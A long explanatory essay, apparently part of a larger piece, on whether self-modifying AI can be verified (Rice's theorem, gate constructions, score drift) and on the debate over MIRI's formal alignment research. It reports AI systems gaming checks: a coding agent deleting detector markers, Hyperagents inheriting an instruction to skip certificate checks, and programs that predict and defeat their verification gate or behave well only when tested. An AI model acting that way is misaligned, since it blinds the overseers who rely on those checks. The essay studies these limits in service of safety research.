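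*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tries to measure how good a test must be before an agent improves itself unattended. Its measure gives zero to a test that approves everything. In the experiment, weaker tests selected worse changes, but with only 20 tasks the effect wasn't statistically significant. One test wrongly approved four of 80 attempts, all on the same task. Because errors can cluster this way, 80 attempts at 20 tasks are weaker evidence than 80 independent ones, and the same applies to the three billion clean tests in the earlier calculation.

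If a bad edit gets through, engineers can restore an earlier version. The same paper found that a saved copy restores the old state exactly, whereas asking the agent to work out how to undo its change does not. Backups therefore improve on the situation Yudkowsky assumed, in which a corrupted goal stays corrupted, but only if somebody notices the corruption. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object the robot broke.

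More practice on good tests may not remove the corruption either. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can edit both a working agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. The researchers planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates. In response, the system added a standing instruction not to check whether websites are genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark, which did not give the system sufficient reason to remove the instruction.

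Pu and colleagues' survey found that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement procedures focus on gains in ability. Fewer also check whether the same system still obeys its constraints and whether people can still intervene.

### How laboratories judged their own models in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were using their models for part of the research that produces the next models, a form of self-modification in which people still take part in every generation. In September, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

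The measure tracks how much of the work the AI directs. People can use it to see when their own share of the checking is shrinking, but it can't show whether Claude's successors will keep its goals. Using Claude to rate Claude's work also risks the kind of shared error that misled the robot, unless people check a good sample of the ratings.

OpenAI proposed safety cases in the same month. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. A theorem such as the seL4 proof can be part of a safety case, but the rest of the argument usually comes from tests, monitoring and limits on what the system can do. Neither Anthropic's measure nor OpenAI's proposal relies on a proof of friendliness, and if an AI helps design its successor, developers would have to make the safety case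 again for each new model.

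## What no automatic check of self-modifications can guarantee

A better test would have caught the robot's faulty success detector and the coding agent that deleted its markers. But no program can correctly decide, for every proposed rewrite, whether it is an improvement. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. Correctly adding any two whole numbers is a property of this kind. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can take the code of an arbitrary program and always finish with a correct answer about whether it has the property.

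A commenter in the forum thread *design implement and verify* described a program that is hard to classify. It takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and runs another program, T, for *a* steps. If T is still running, it returns *a* + *b*, and if T has stopped, it returns *a* + *b* − 1. It always adds correctly only if T never stops. A program that could determine whether any program adds correctly could therefore determine whether any given T will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

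If an AI's friendliness depends only on what it outputs, then no program can sort all possible AIs into friendly and unfriendly ones either.

### Why engineers can still verify programs

The theorem is about arbitrary programs, which engineers rarely have to deal with. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable. It was a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, who had used the theory of computation to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence. Engineers can choose a program they understand, a point Yudkowsky made about chips that multiply. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) also disputes Alfonseca's conclusion, and argues that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a trait such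 as being moral or contained is decidable.

The theorem also doesn't cover questions about how a program runs. *Rice's theorem*, an online reference article, gives the example of whether a program stops within five steps, which can be checked by running it for five steps. A checker that sometimes answers "I don't know" can still be right whenever it gives a definite answer.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues argued that since nobody can test an arbitrary AI for alignment after it is finished, designers could instead build AIs only from a finite set of operations that they have proved aligned. Melo and colleagues also wanted every such AI to be certain to stop after finitely many steps. *Scientific Reports* published a version of their paper in 2025.

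Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that alignment can't be verified in general even if we consider only finite machines. A program can in principle check one finite system exhaustively, but by a theorem from 1950, no program can decide, for every safety requirement, whether it holds in all possible finite systems. Even one system may be too large to check, as chess is with its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. This is a good objection to exhaustive checking, but a weaker one to building a system from proved parts, where the proof for the whole comes from the proofs for the parts. The difficulty with that approach is finding operations that are powerful enough for a general AI and stay aligned in every combination.

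The formal programme's standard reply to Rice's theorem is therefore convincing for the first version of an AI, because the designers choose that version. It is also convincing for later versions if the AI picks them from a class that the designers built to be provable. But if the AI is allowed to write any program as its successor, the gate has to check something much closer to an arbitrary program. The gate can require a proof for each candidate, but it will then reject good candidates that have none.

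Human programmers don't write software whose behaviour depends on whether some unrelated program ever stops, and the commenter on the forum thread thought this was why verification usually works. But a search that keeps whatever passes an automatic check isn't limited to the kinds of programs people write, and it could produce programs whose behaviour depends on the check itself.

### A rewrite that is bad only if accepted

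Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) build such a program in the preprint *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They want a gate to be *sound*, meaning that it accepts only improvements, and *complete*, meaning that it accepts all of them. The gate must also be a program that always returns a verdict.

Suppose that a fire alarm's current program never sounds the alarm. A proposed replacement contains the gate's code and a copy of its own code. When there is a fire, the replacement first computes whether the gate would accept it. If so, it stays silent, like the current program. If not, it sounds the alarm. A gate that accepts this replacement has accepted a program no better than the old one, and a gate that rejects it has turned down an improvement.

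In the formal proof, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 for a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The argument also works for any other score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. The argument requires that the gate finish, because otherwise the candidate would wait forever for a verdict, and that candidates be able to run or predict the gate.

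Moser and colleagues write that their proof techniques are classical and that this first result nearly restates Rice's theorem. They add a specific candidate that defeats each gate, along with several extensions. They also provide a Lean version of their three main theorems, so an error in those proofs is unlikely. The more important question is how well the model fits real systems.

The theorem rules out an automatic gate that is both sound and complete, meaning one that never accepts a harmful change and never rejects a good one. A gate can be sound by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. A builder who cares mainly about safety can give up completeness and still have a gate that accepts nothing harmful.

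The Gödel machine makes this choice by requiring a proof. Moser and colleagues show that any such check, if its axioms are true, must miss infinitely many improvements. A program could list every provable improvement by working through all possible proofs in order, but no program can list every *true* improvement, because that would require recognising every current program that never produces the right output, including those that run forever. If the check missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of provable ones would produce the complete list that no program can generate.

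For this score, the gate misses an improvement only when the current program runs forever and no proof shows that it does. If the axioms prove that the current program fails, running a successful candidate until it outputs 1 completes a proof of the improvement. A requirement such as "never gives an overdose" would cause more trouble, because the claim about the candidate would also cover an unlimited future, and some true claims of that kind have no proof.

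### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

Finding one improvement might be easier than judging every candidate. Moser and colleagues consider a search program that can read the code of whatever generates the candidates. The search program must return an improvement if the generator offers any, and nothing otherwise.

This is impossible too. Their generator proposes one special candidate, followed by endless copies of the current program. The special candidate works out whether the search program would choose it, then performs badly if so and well if not. The search program therefore either chooses a bad candidate or misses the only improvement available.

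No gate that flips coins can always finish and give the right verdict on every candidate with a probability of at least two thirds, even though the flips are unpredictable. Suppose such a gate existed and flipped ten coins. An ordinary program could run it on all 1,024 possible sequences and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. That program would be a perfect gate, which can't exist. The same argument works when the number of flips varies, because a gate that finishes for every sequence has only finitely many sequences to try.

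Keeping the gate's code secret helps against a particular attacker, who can't copy code he hasn't seen, but it doesn't make the gate sound and complete, because the candidate that defeats it still exists. Secrecy may also become less effective over time, since an AI that submits many rewrites can learn to predict the next verdict from past acceptances, rejections and reviewers' comments. A gate that changes with experience has the same weakness, because for each state it can be in, some candidate defeats it.

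The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't purely a program. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. But their result doesn't show that people judge rewrites well, and a candidate that could predict a reviewer might exploit her in the same way.

### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

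The candidates in these proofs run the gate inside themselves, which takes time. Suppose a gate tests at most 100 candidates and gives each of them one minute to do its task. A candidate that first runs the whole gate will still be running it when its minute is up, so it fails.

Moser and colleagues prove that with such limits, including one on the time for generating each proposal, a gate can try the candidates in turn and return the first one that scores higher than the current program. The gate always finishes, returns only higher-scoring candidates, and finds one if there is any among the 100. The limits can vary from one time to the next, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

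The result extends to AIs that interact with their surroundings only if we also assume finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and exact probabilities for how the surroundings will respond. These assumptions are reasonable for a board game, but for a hospital they amount to having a nearly perfect world model.

The recovered guarantee covers only what a candidate does within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how much this can matter by constructing a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a one-minute limit, and the first program solves all ten but takes two minutes on each. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail another.

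| Updates so far | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates. Secrecy would not help, because none of these programs tries to predict or deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a three-minute limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how quickly hidden losses could grow if the AI adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

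In this example, the true score is never lower than the measured one, because a task solved within a minute also counts towards the true score. A measured score of 8 would therefore guarantee a true score of at least 8. Many real tests don't give this guarantee, including the one that the coding agent beat by deleting its detector's markers. A test of friendliness could fail in the same way if an AI behaved well only during tests. The drift result is therefore a serious problem for the testing approach, even though it involves no undecidable questions and would be easy to fix here.

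### Bounded risk and endless safe changes

A gate that makes occasional mistakes may be good enough if its mistakes become rare quickly. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint from March 2026, examines whether such a gate can satisfy two conditions. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a change at step *n* if the change is unsafe, and let *a*ₙ be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The sum of all the δₙ must be finite, which keeps the total risk bounded. The sum of all the *a*ₙ must be infinite, so that the gate never in effect stops accepting safe changes. A gate that accepted harmless but useless changes forever would meet the second condition, because a safe change need not be an improvement.

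The conditions can conflict when the gate judges each change by a few measured features and safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any set of feature values that includes some safe changes also includes some unsafe ones. The gate can then lower its risk only by rejecting more safe changes. Formally, *a*ₙ ≤ *C*δₙ^β, where *C* is a constant and β is between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose each change gets a single score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate then performs like this:

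| Chance of accepting an unsafe change | Chance of accepting a safe change |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% |

If the gate's risk is 1% at the first step and 1%/*n*² at step *n*, its risks add up to about 1.6%. But even if the AI proposed a safe change at every step forever, the gate would accept an average of about 0.25 changes in total, so it would most likely never accept any.

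The preprint's main theorem extends this to every schedule in which the risk falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*^*p*, for some constant *c* and some *p* above 1. The sum of the *a*ₙ is then finite. The theorem requires the overlap to meet a precise condition on its strength, and bell curves like these meet it.

The two conditions aren't incompatible in general, since designers could aim for a schedule in which the risk falls more slowly. With a risk of 1/(*n* ln² *n*), starting at *n* = 2, the sum is finite, yet the best gate in the bell-curve example can go on accepting safe changes forever. The preprint acknowledges this but calls the faster schedules the practically relevant ones.

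But the slower schedule doesn't help much in practice. Over a million steps with risks that add up to 1, no gate in the bell-curve example can accept more than about 87 safe changes on average under any schedule. A total risk of 1 is also far too high for safety, because it allows one unsafe acceptance on average if every proposal is unsafe. The example also makes safe and unsafe changes easier to tell apart than they were in the author's measurements on three physical systems, where the centres were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. With a separation of 0.09 standard deviations, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes accepts only about 1.3% of safe ones.

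To get around this limit, the preprint uses a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. Suppose a delivery robot always stays at least 20 cm from every obstacle, and changing its settings by one unit shifts its path by at most 100 cm. Any change of less than 0.2 units then shifts the path by less than 20 cm, so the robot can't hit anything. A gate that accepts exactly these changes never accepts an unsafe one, and if the AI keeps proposing small changes, the gate can keep accepting safe ones forever. The preprint estimates that such a gate would accept about 500,000 safe changes in a million steps, assuming half of the safe proposals are small enough.

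The proof covers only the situations in which somebody has checked the 20 cm margin. It also requires the robot to stay close to its original settings. To move further from them, engineers would have to choose a new starting point and establish a new margin there, which is difficult if the robot is to become much more capable than the one they first understood.

The preprint presents this as a difference between classifying changes and verifying them, but the first kind of gate also receives only a few features, while the second receives every setting. Measuring the distance from a safe starting point is also a yes-or-no classification. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe changes exist within 0.2 units of that point, so the overlap assumption is false for the full settings. The theorem therefore limits gates that rely on a summary, such as a handful of test scores, but not every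 gate that works without a formal proof.

An experiment on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, used the same method to control changes to 147,456 adjustable numbers. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the safe region passed, but so did 92 of the 100 tested outside it, so the gate would have rejected many harmless changes. The zero risk depends on an estimate of the model's sensitivity, which the author made by trying random changes and multiplying the result by five. He proved zero risk without such an estimate only for systems with up to 17,408 adjustable numbers. He also calculated that for Qwen-7B, a much larger model, only about two training steps would fit inside the safe region.

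### Whether a guarantee survives the next rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint is also about systems that were safe when checked. He considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that no program can decide, for every starting program, whether the rewrite preserves its status as safe or unsafe.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe", rather than to "the program is safe". It assumes that a successor's behaviour depends only on the present program's behaviour, that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor, and that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor.

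Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system will be safe after its next rewrite, even if people know it is safe now, unless its behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and his own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rewrite makes it answer only the input 0. The rewrite makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present program is safe also knows that the next one won't be. The undecidable question is whether the present program is safe.

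A single proof can also cover a system whose behaviour keeps changing forever. Suppose a hospital pump must never give more than 10 mg in one dose. Its first version gives at most 5 mg, and each rewrite raises the maximum halfway to 10 mg, so the next versions give at most 7.5 mg, 8.75 mg and so on. One line of algebra shows that no version exceeds 10 mg. The rewriting rule can still satisfy the theorem's assumptions, for instance if it would turn a pump that gives no doses into one that gives 20 mg.

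The theorem therefore rules out a procedure that predicts how rewriting affects every program. It doesn't rule out proving, as Yudkowsky wanted, that all successors of one suitably chosen program keep a certain property. Löb's theorem is the more direct obstacle to such a proof.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AGI supervise another doesn't solve the problem. A supervisor weaker than the AGI will miss some of its behaviour, while an equally capable one will need its own supervisor, and so on indefinitely. He assumes in his proof that every supervisor is a general AI that modifies itself. A proof checker is not a general AI and does not modify itself, yet it can check a proof about a far more capable system.

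His argument is stronger against checkers that only observe behaviour. If a checker tests finitely many inputs at each stage, a system could behave perfectly on those inputs and badly on all the others. The checker would then approve every version, even though all of them would be unsafe. This construction assumes that the system's builder knows which inputs the checker will test, and it doesn't apply to a checker that reads the code. Even if such a system is unlikely to arise by accident, a perfect test record can't rule it out.

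Checking also takes time, and a system that starts using its new version immediately will run without approval until the check is finished. Keeping the old version running until then avoids this. That is easy for a pump that already works well, but harder when the rewrite is an urgent repair, because the old version keeps giving the wrong dose during the check.

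## Doubts about formal design from its own researchers and funders

Critics of formal design have argued that the mathematics is too hard to finish or to get right, that it describes a kind of machine nobody will build, and that it will arrive after people need it. These objections are often conflated. A new theorem helps answer the first, but it doesn't make the theory apply to a neural network, and a theory that does apply is no use if it comes ten years late.

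Some of the most detailed criticism came from people deciding whether to fund the work and from advisers who had worked on it.

### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. He imagined that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI, had a formal argument that the AI's utility function was Friendly, and had got 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on.

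Most of his worries were about the premises of the argument. The formal definition of safety might not match what the programmers meant, or it might match, and what they meant might be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. The AI's way of learning about the world might have a flaw that showed up only after the AI had changed its surroundings. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where, after decades of practice, researchers still publish faulty security proofs or correct proofs about the wrong definition of security.

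Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%. He based it on an intuition that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan risked the world on a theory that no experiment had tested.

The first person to reply in the forum thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* argued that Friendliness is hard but not trying is worse, because an AI built without that effort would almost certainly be unfriendly. That is a good answer if the only choice is between a careful maximiser and a careless one. Another participant worried that a near miss could be worse than a complete failure, since an AI that got human values almost right might keep people alive in a terrible condition. Nobody in the thread could estimate how likely that outcome was.

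Karnofsky thought that a kind of program he called a tool would be safer than either maximiser. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the result. He argued that programmers can usually leave out that last step, even in a very intelligent program. A tool could also take part in self-improvement that stops after a set number of rounds and produces a better tool. A powerful tool might help people so much with the theory of Friendliness that all the earlier work became moot.

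Karnofsky argued that the theory was too hard to get right, that it addressed agents when people could build tools instead, and that those tools might make it obsolete.

### Yudkowsky's answer about tools

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that is difficult to turn into a program. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. Designers would therefore want the tool to produce plans that people can understand. But then the program has to model its user and choose explanations by their effect on that user.

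In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The tool accurately tells him that he will soon die of it. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, so the plan scores very well. If the designers reward good outcomes instead of accurate explanations, the tool may tell the patient something false that leads him to do what it rates as best.

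Yudkowsky also doubted that a tool could be both very capable and simple. Researchers needed about 30 years and a cluster of computers to find a program that solves any Rubik's cube position in at most 20 moves. A tool that outdid humanity on problems like this would need to do original computer science and write its own code.

He also did not accept that software naturally takes the form of tools. People tend to notice software that asks them things and forget software that acts on its own, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or place trading orders in microseconds.

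He conceded that the institute would spend less effort on reflective mathematics if everyone knew in advance that the AI would never modify itself. He thought this would remove "only one dimension of the work", since a planning tool would still need a model of the world, a way to find its user within that model, and specialists who could see what might go wrong. But that dimension includes most of the work on tiling.

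Language models are an awkward case for both men. They answer questions in text, much as Karnofsky expected, and nobody has to write a utility function for them. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine, ordinary code carries out their suggestions. Calculating and executing are indeed separate steps, which also makes it easy to add execution to a system that only calculates.

Karnofsky had anticipated the objection that people might build agents in a race for power. He replied that such people would hardly slow down to use a theory of Friendliness, so the right precaution was to stop them from launching unsafe agents. His argument doesn't depend on any mathematics, and Yudkowsky's reply about tools doesn't answer it.

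### Open Philanthropy reviews the mathematics

Karnofsky had doubts about timing before he wrote his essay. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, hoped for tools such as tripwires that would make AGI safer. He conceded that their value was hard to judge because no one knew how long it would be before they might be needed. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue. Two years later, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he was still asking whether the mathematics was likely to have a direct impact on how AI turned out. Yudkowsky said "I guess so" when Karnofsky suggested that MIRI had a dual goal of doing useful work and attracting the right community of people.

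By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants for a large foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff found MIRI so hard to assess that they organised a special review, for which MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, which means assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to prove or refute. The fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on reflection in the theorem prover HOL.

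Two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. The fifth result, logical induction, hadn't been written up yet, so MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer who also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Everyone on the funder's side then met for a day to compare impressions.

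Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research. The reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper the main exception. The reviewed work as a whole looked like what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

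This comparison covers only five results, so it is less damning than it sounds. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff and avoided older papers that Christiano might have helped write. A MIRI employee later complained that the review also left out the one submitted paper that MIRI had written for academic readers.

The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, by about 2036. That judgement combines two of the charges. MIRI's theory might be of little use for understanding neural networks, even if deep learning took until 2060 and MIRI had plenty of time. It might also be unfinished when it was needed, even if somebody built a logical, transparent AI in 2030 that it might fit.

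MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticism reasonable. It had predicted, without much confidence, that the reviewers would not be impressed. It mainly disagreed with them about two papers they considered unimportant. Those papers had led directly to logical induction, so MIRI was more confident than the reviewers that they were steps in the right direction.

### Why the funder paid anyway

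Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave it $500,000 instead. Its staff were unsure of their verdict because few people were qualified to judge the work. They also noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic. They credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning an AI's values in detail as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. Part of the money was to thank MIRI for the time it had put into the review.

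Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) then announced a much bigger grant of $3.75 million over three years, which covered about half of MIRI's annual budget. The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. The advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the funder had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Good Ventures lists a further $2,652,500 over two years.

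The funder was paying for a long shot that few others would fund, so the grants aren't evidence that it had changed its mind about the most likely outcome. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, defended MIRI on similar grounds in a 2017 post quoted in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*. She argued that a field should spread its efforts over different reasonable assumptions, and that MIRI was working from a combination no other group was exploring.

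### Dewey and Christiano: the wrong kind of system

Dewey (2017) gave the fullest account of the funder's doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. MIRI used the name "highly reliable agent design" for its attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, including decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Rice and Manheim (2022) later called it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

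Dewey agreed with much of the case for formal design. He accepted that some mistakes in an advanced AI's design would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they had no description of what the AI was doing. But he doubted that this research would supply that description. He could find no example of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. The closest candidate was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired them, but MIRI was hoping for much more than inspiration.

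AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, illustrates the difficulty. Its designers understood the search procedure and the rule that adjusted its neural networks, but not the reasoning the trained networks had come to use. A theory of ideal agents might describe only what the designers already understood and leave out the learned reasoning that chose the moves. Dewey thought it might even be possible to describe a neural network as a rough approximation to some ideal reasoner without learning anything about how it could fail.

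He was also bothered that so few AI researchers were enthusiastic. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put them off, since he thought philosophers had undervalued its decision theory for a similar reason. But the reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised one of them, which he wouldn't expect from people dismissing an outsider.

Dewey gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% when he took other alignment research into account.

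The alternative he had in mind came largely from Christiano. Engineers would train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with them when it was unsure. Christiano argued that the AI wouldn't need a perfect model of what people want, because it needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would rather not be killed. He pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by a huge crater of behaviour that is good enough. An AI anywhere in the crater asks people what to do and doesn't manipulate them, so they can guide it to the right behaviour.

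If Christiano is right, a small error in the goal is survivable, and there is much less reason to demand a complete theory. His argument is convincing for an AI that keeps asking, but weaker for one that rewrites itself, because a rewrite can remove that behavior, just as the coding agent removed the markers its detector relied on. Dewey acknowledged that keeping an AI aligned far beyond human ability might be much harder with learned rules than with formally specified ones, and that little work had been done on the question.

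In the comments, Dai objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, while CEV had drawn less of the same criticism because it was vague. He thought MIRI's approach would face several of the same problems as his own. Logical inductors, for example, may have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. If so, he argued, researchers should work on the shared problems before turning to self-reference or decision theory.

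Dai also pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and that two of them worked for OpenAI, which had received a grant without a comparable review by sceptics. Steinhardt replied that he was critical of deep learning himself, and that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and gradually moved towards machine learning. Both points seem fair. Christiano understood the mathematics when he changed direction, but a panel with one more logician might have judged the papers differently.

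### Understanding instead of a finished proof

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied to Dewey that he didn't expect an AGI's code to be "literally bug-free or literally proven-safe" before it was worth running. This differs greatly from the argument about a billion rewrites. He expected a serious flaw to stop the system from working at all, or make it misbehave so obviously that its developers would know not to deploy it.

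He worried that a small early decision could make every later version hard to align. He compared this to the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that mishandle the marker can read or write past the end of the text, and attackers were still exploiting this decades later.

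The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* had also claimed only that foundational research would make it easier to develop aligned systems. On this view, the reason to study logical uncertainty is that any AI that thinks about the real world will have beliefs it hasn't fully worked out, and people who don't understand such reasoning will have to design it by trial and error. The case for the research doesn't depend on foreseeing a particular accident. Soares thought AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that the field already had. He preferred to be judged by examples like Shannon's theory of information and Bayes's theory of probability.

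Sotala suggested, more modestly, that a theory of agents could be useful in the way temporal logic is useful to programmers, even if it describes only part of a system. When two processes in a computer change the same data, they can overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Programmers use temporal logic to specify, for instance, that a process that requests access will eventually get it. The logic doesn't cover screen layout or memory use, and nobody considers it a complete description of the program.

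Yudkowsky made the case for such work in an October 2018 dialogue set in a world that has rockets but no Newtonian mechanics. A researcher wants to know how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round planet forever. A critic complains that nobody plans to travel to the Moon by cannonball and that real planets have weather. The researcher answers that until they can solve the simple problem, they don't know how to aim at the Moon at all, and that studying the weather won't help.

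The analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks idealised problems are a waste of time, but it answers Dewey less well. Rockets and cannonballs obey the same laws, and Dewey was questioning whether neural networks and ideal agents have that much in common.

A few weeks later, Demski and Garrabrant began publishing an illustrated series on "embedded agency". Standard theory treats an agent like a person playing a video game, outside the game and much bigger than it. A real robot is part of the world it is trying to understand, and can change its own parts. The series grouped MIRI's problems under four headings: how such an agent should make decisions, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can delegate to a successor, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it. Tiling belongs under delegation. Demski and Garrabrant presented these as problems they were confused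 about, and did not promise a finished design.

This defence makes the research harder to refute and to evaluate. Anyone can check whether a proof is finished, but it isn't clear how a funder would measure a reduction in confusion. One commenter on Dewey's post complained that the programme had no way to get feedback from experiments.

### MIRI's own verdicts

In its November 2018 strategy update, MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which roughly means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. It also announced that it had started new lines of research in 2017 that involved more engineering, and that it would keep most of the results private.

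In December 2020 MIRI reported that those newer lines of research had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in them to make them MIRI's main effort. The work on agent foundations was a separate programme and continued, so the report was not an admission that the mathematics of tiling had failed, as people sometimes assume.

In a more drastic update in January 2024, MIRI said it now thought it extremely unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time, and it put policy and public communication ahead of research. Later that year it parted ways with its agent foundations team, whose members continued their research elsewhere. MIRI had accepted the criticism that its research would come too late, and it thought the same of all other alignment research, including work on neural networks. But it hadn't concluded that its old agenda addressed the wrong problems.

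The research that funders preferred also has critics. Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective, that "pragmatic" alignment research helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead in the name of safety. If he is right, work close to machine learning shortened the time available to everyone, which the 2016 comparison didn't take into account. A critic of Ngo's account replied that thinking in the earlier period wasn't especially clear either, since the plan had been for a small team, perhaps with a single philosopher, to build a Friendly AI.

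### Who carries on

In late 2024 Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. He had no funding and was recruiting volunteers for ten hours a week. By 2025 he had two co-authors, Hsia and Rapoport. The follow-up on learning to foresee one's own choices appeared in 2026. James Payor's small tiling result also dates from 2025.

Demski continues to work on tiling because he sees it as a study of trust. A machine deciding whether to trust its successor faces much the same problem as a person deciding whether to trust an AI, since neither can predict what the more capable party will do. If theorists can find realistic conditions that justify such trust, people could use them to judge actual systems. He hopes for safety criteria that many researchers accept and that are applied to commercial AI, perhaps through regulation.

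He thinks tiling results have a long way to go before they offer advice that isn't obvious, and suspects this is one reason so few people work on them. He can also imagine researchers completely solving the problem of one AI trusting another, with values specified exactly, but learning little about how people can trust an AI. He therefore wants to extend the theory to agents that serve people who are unsure of their own values, disagree with one another, or use different concepts from the AI's.

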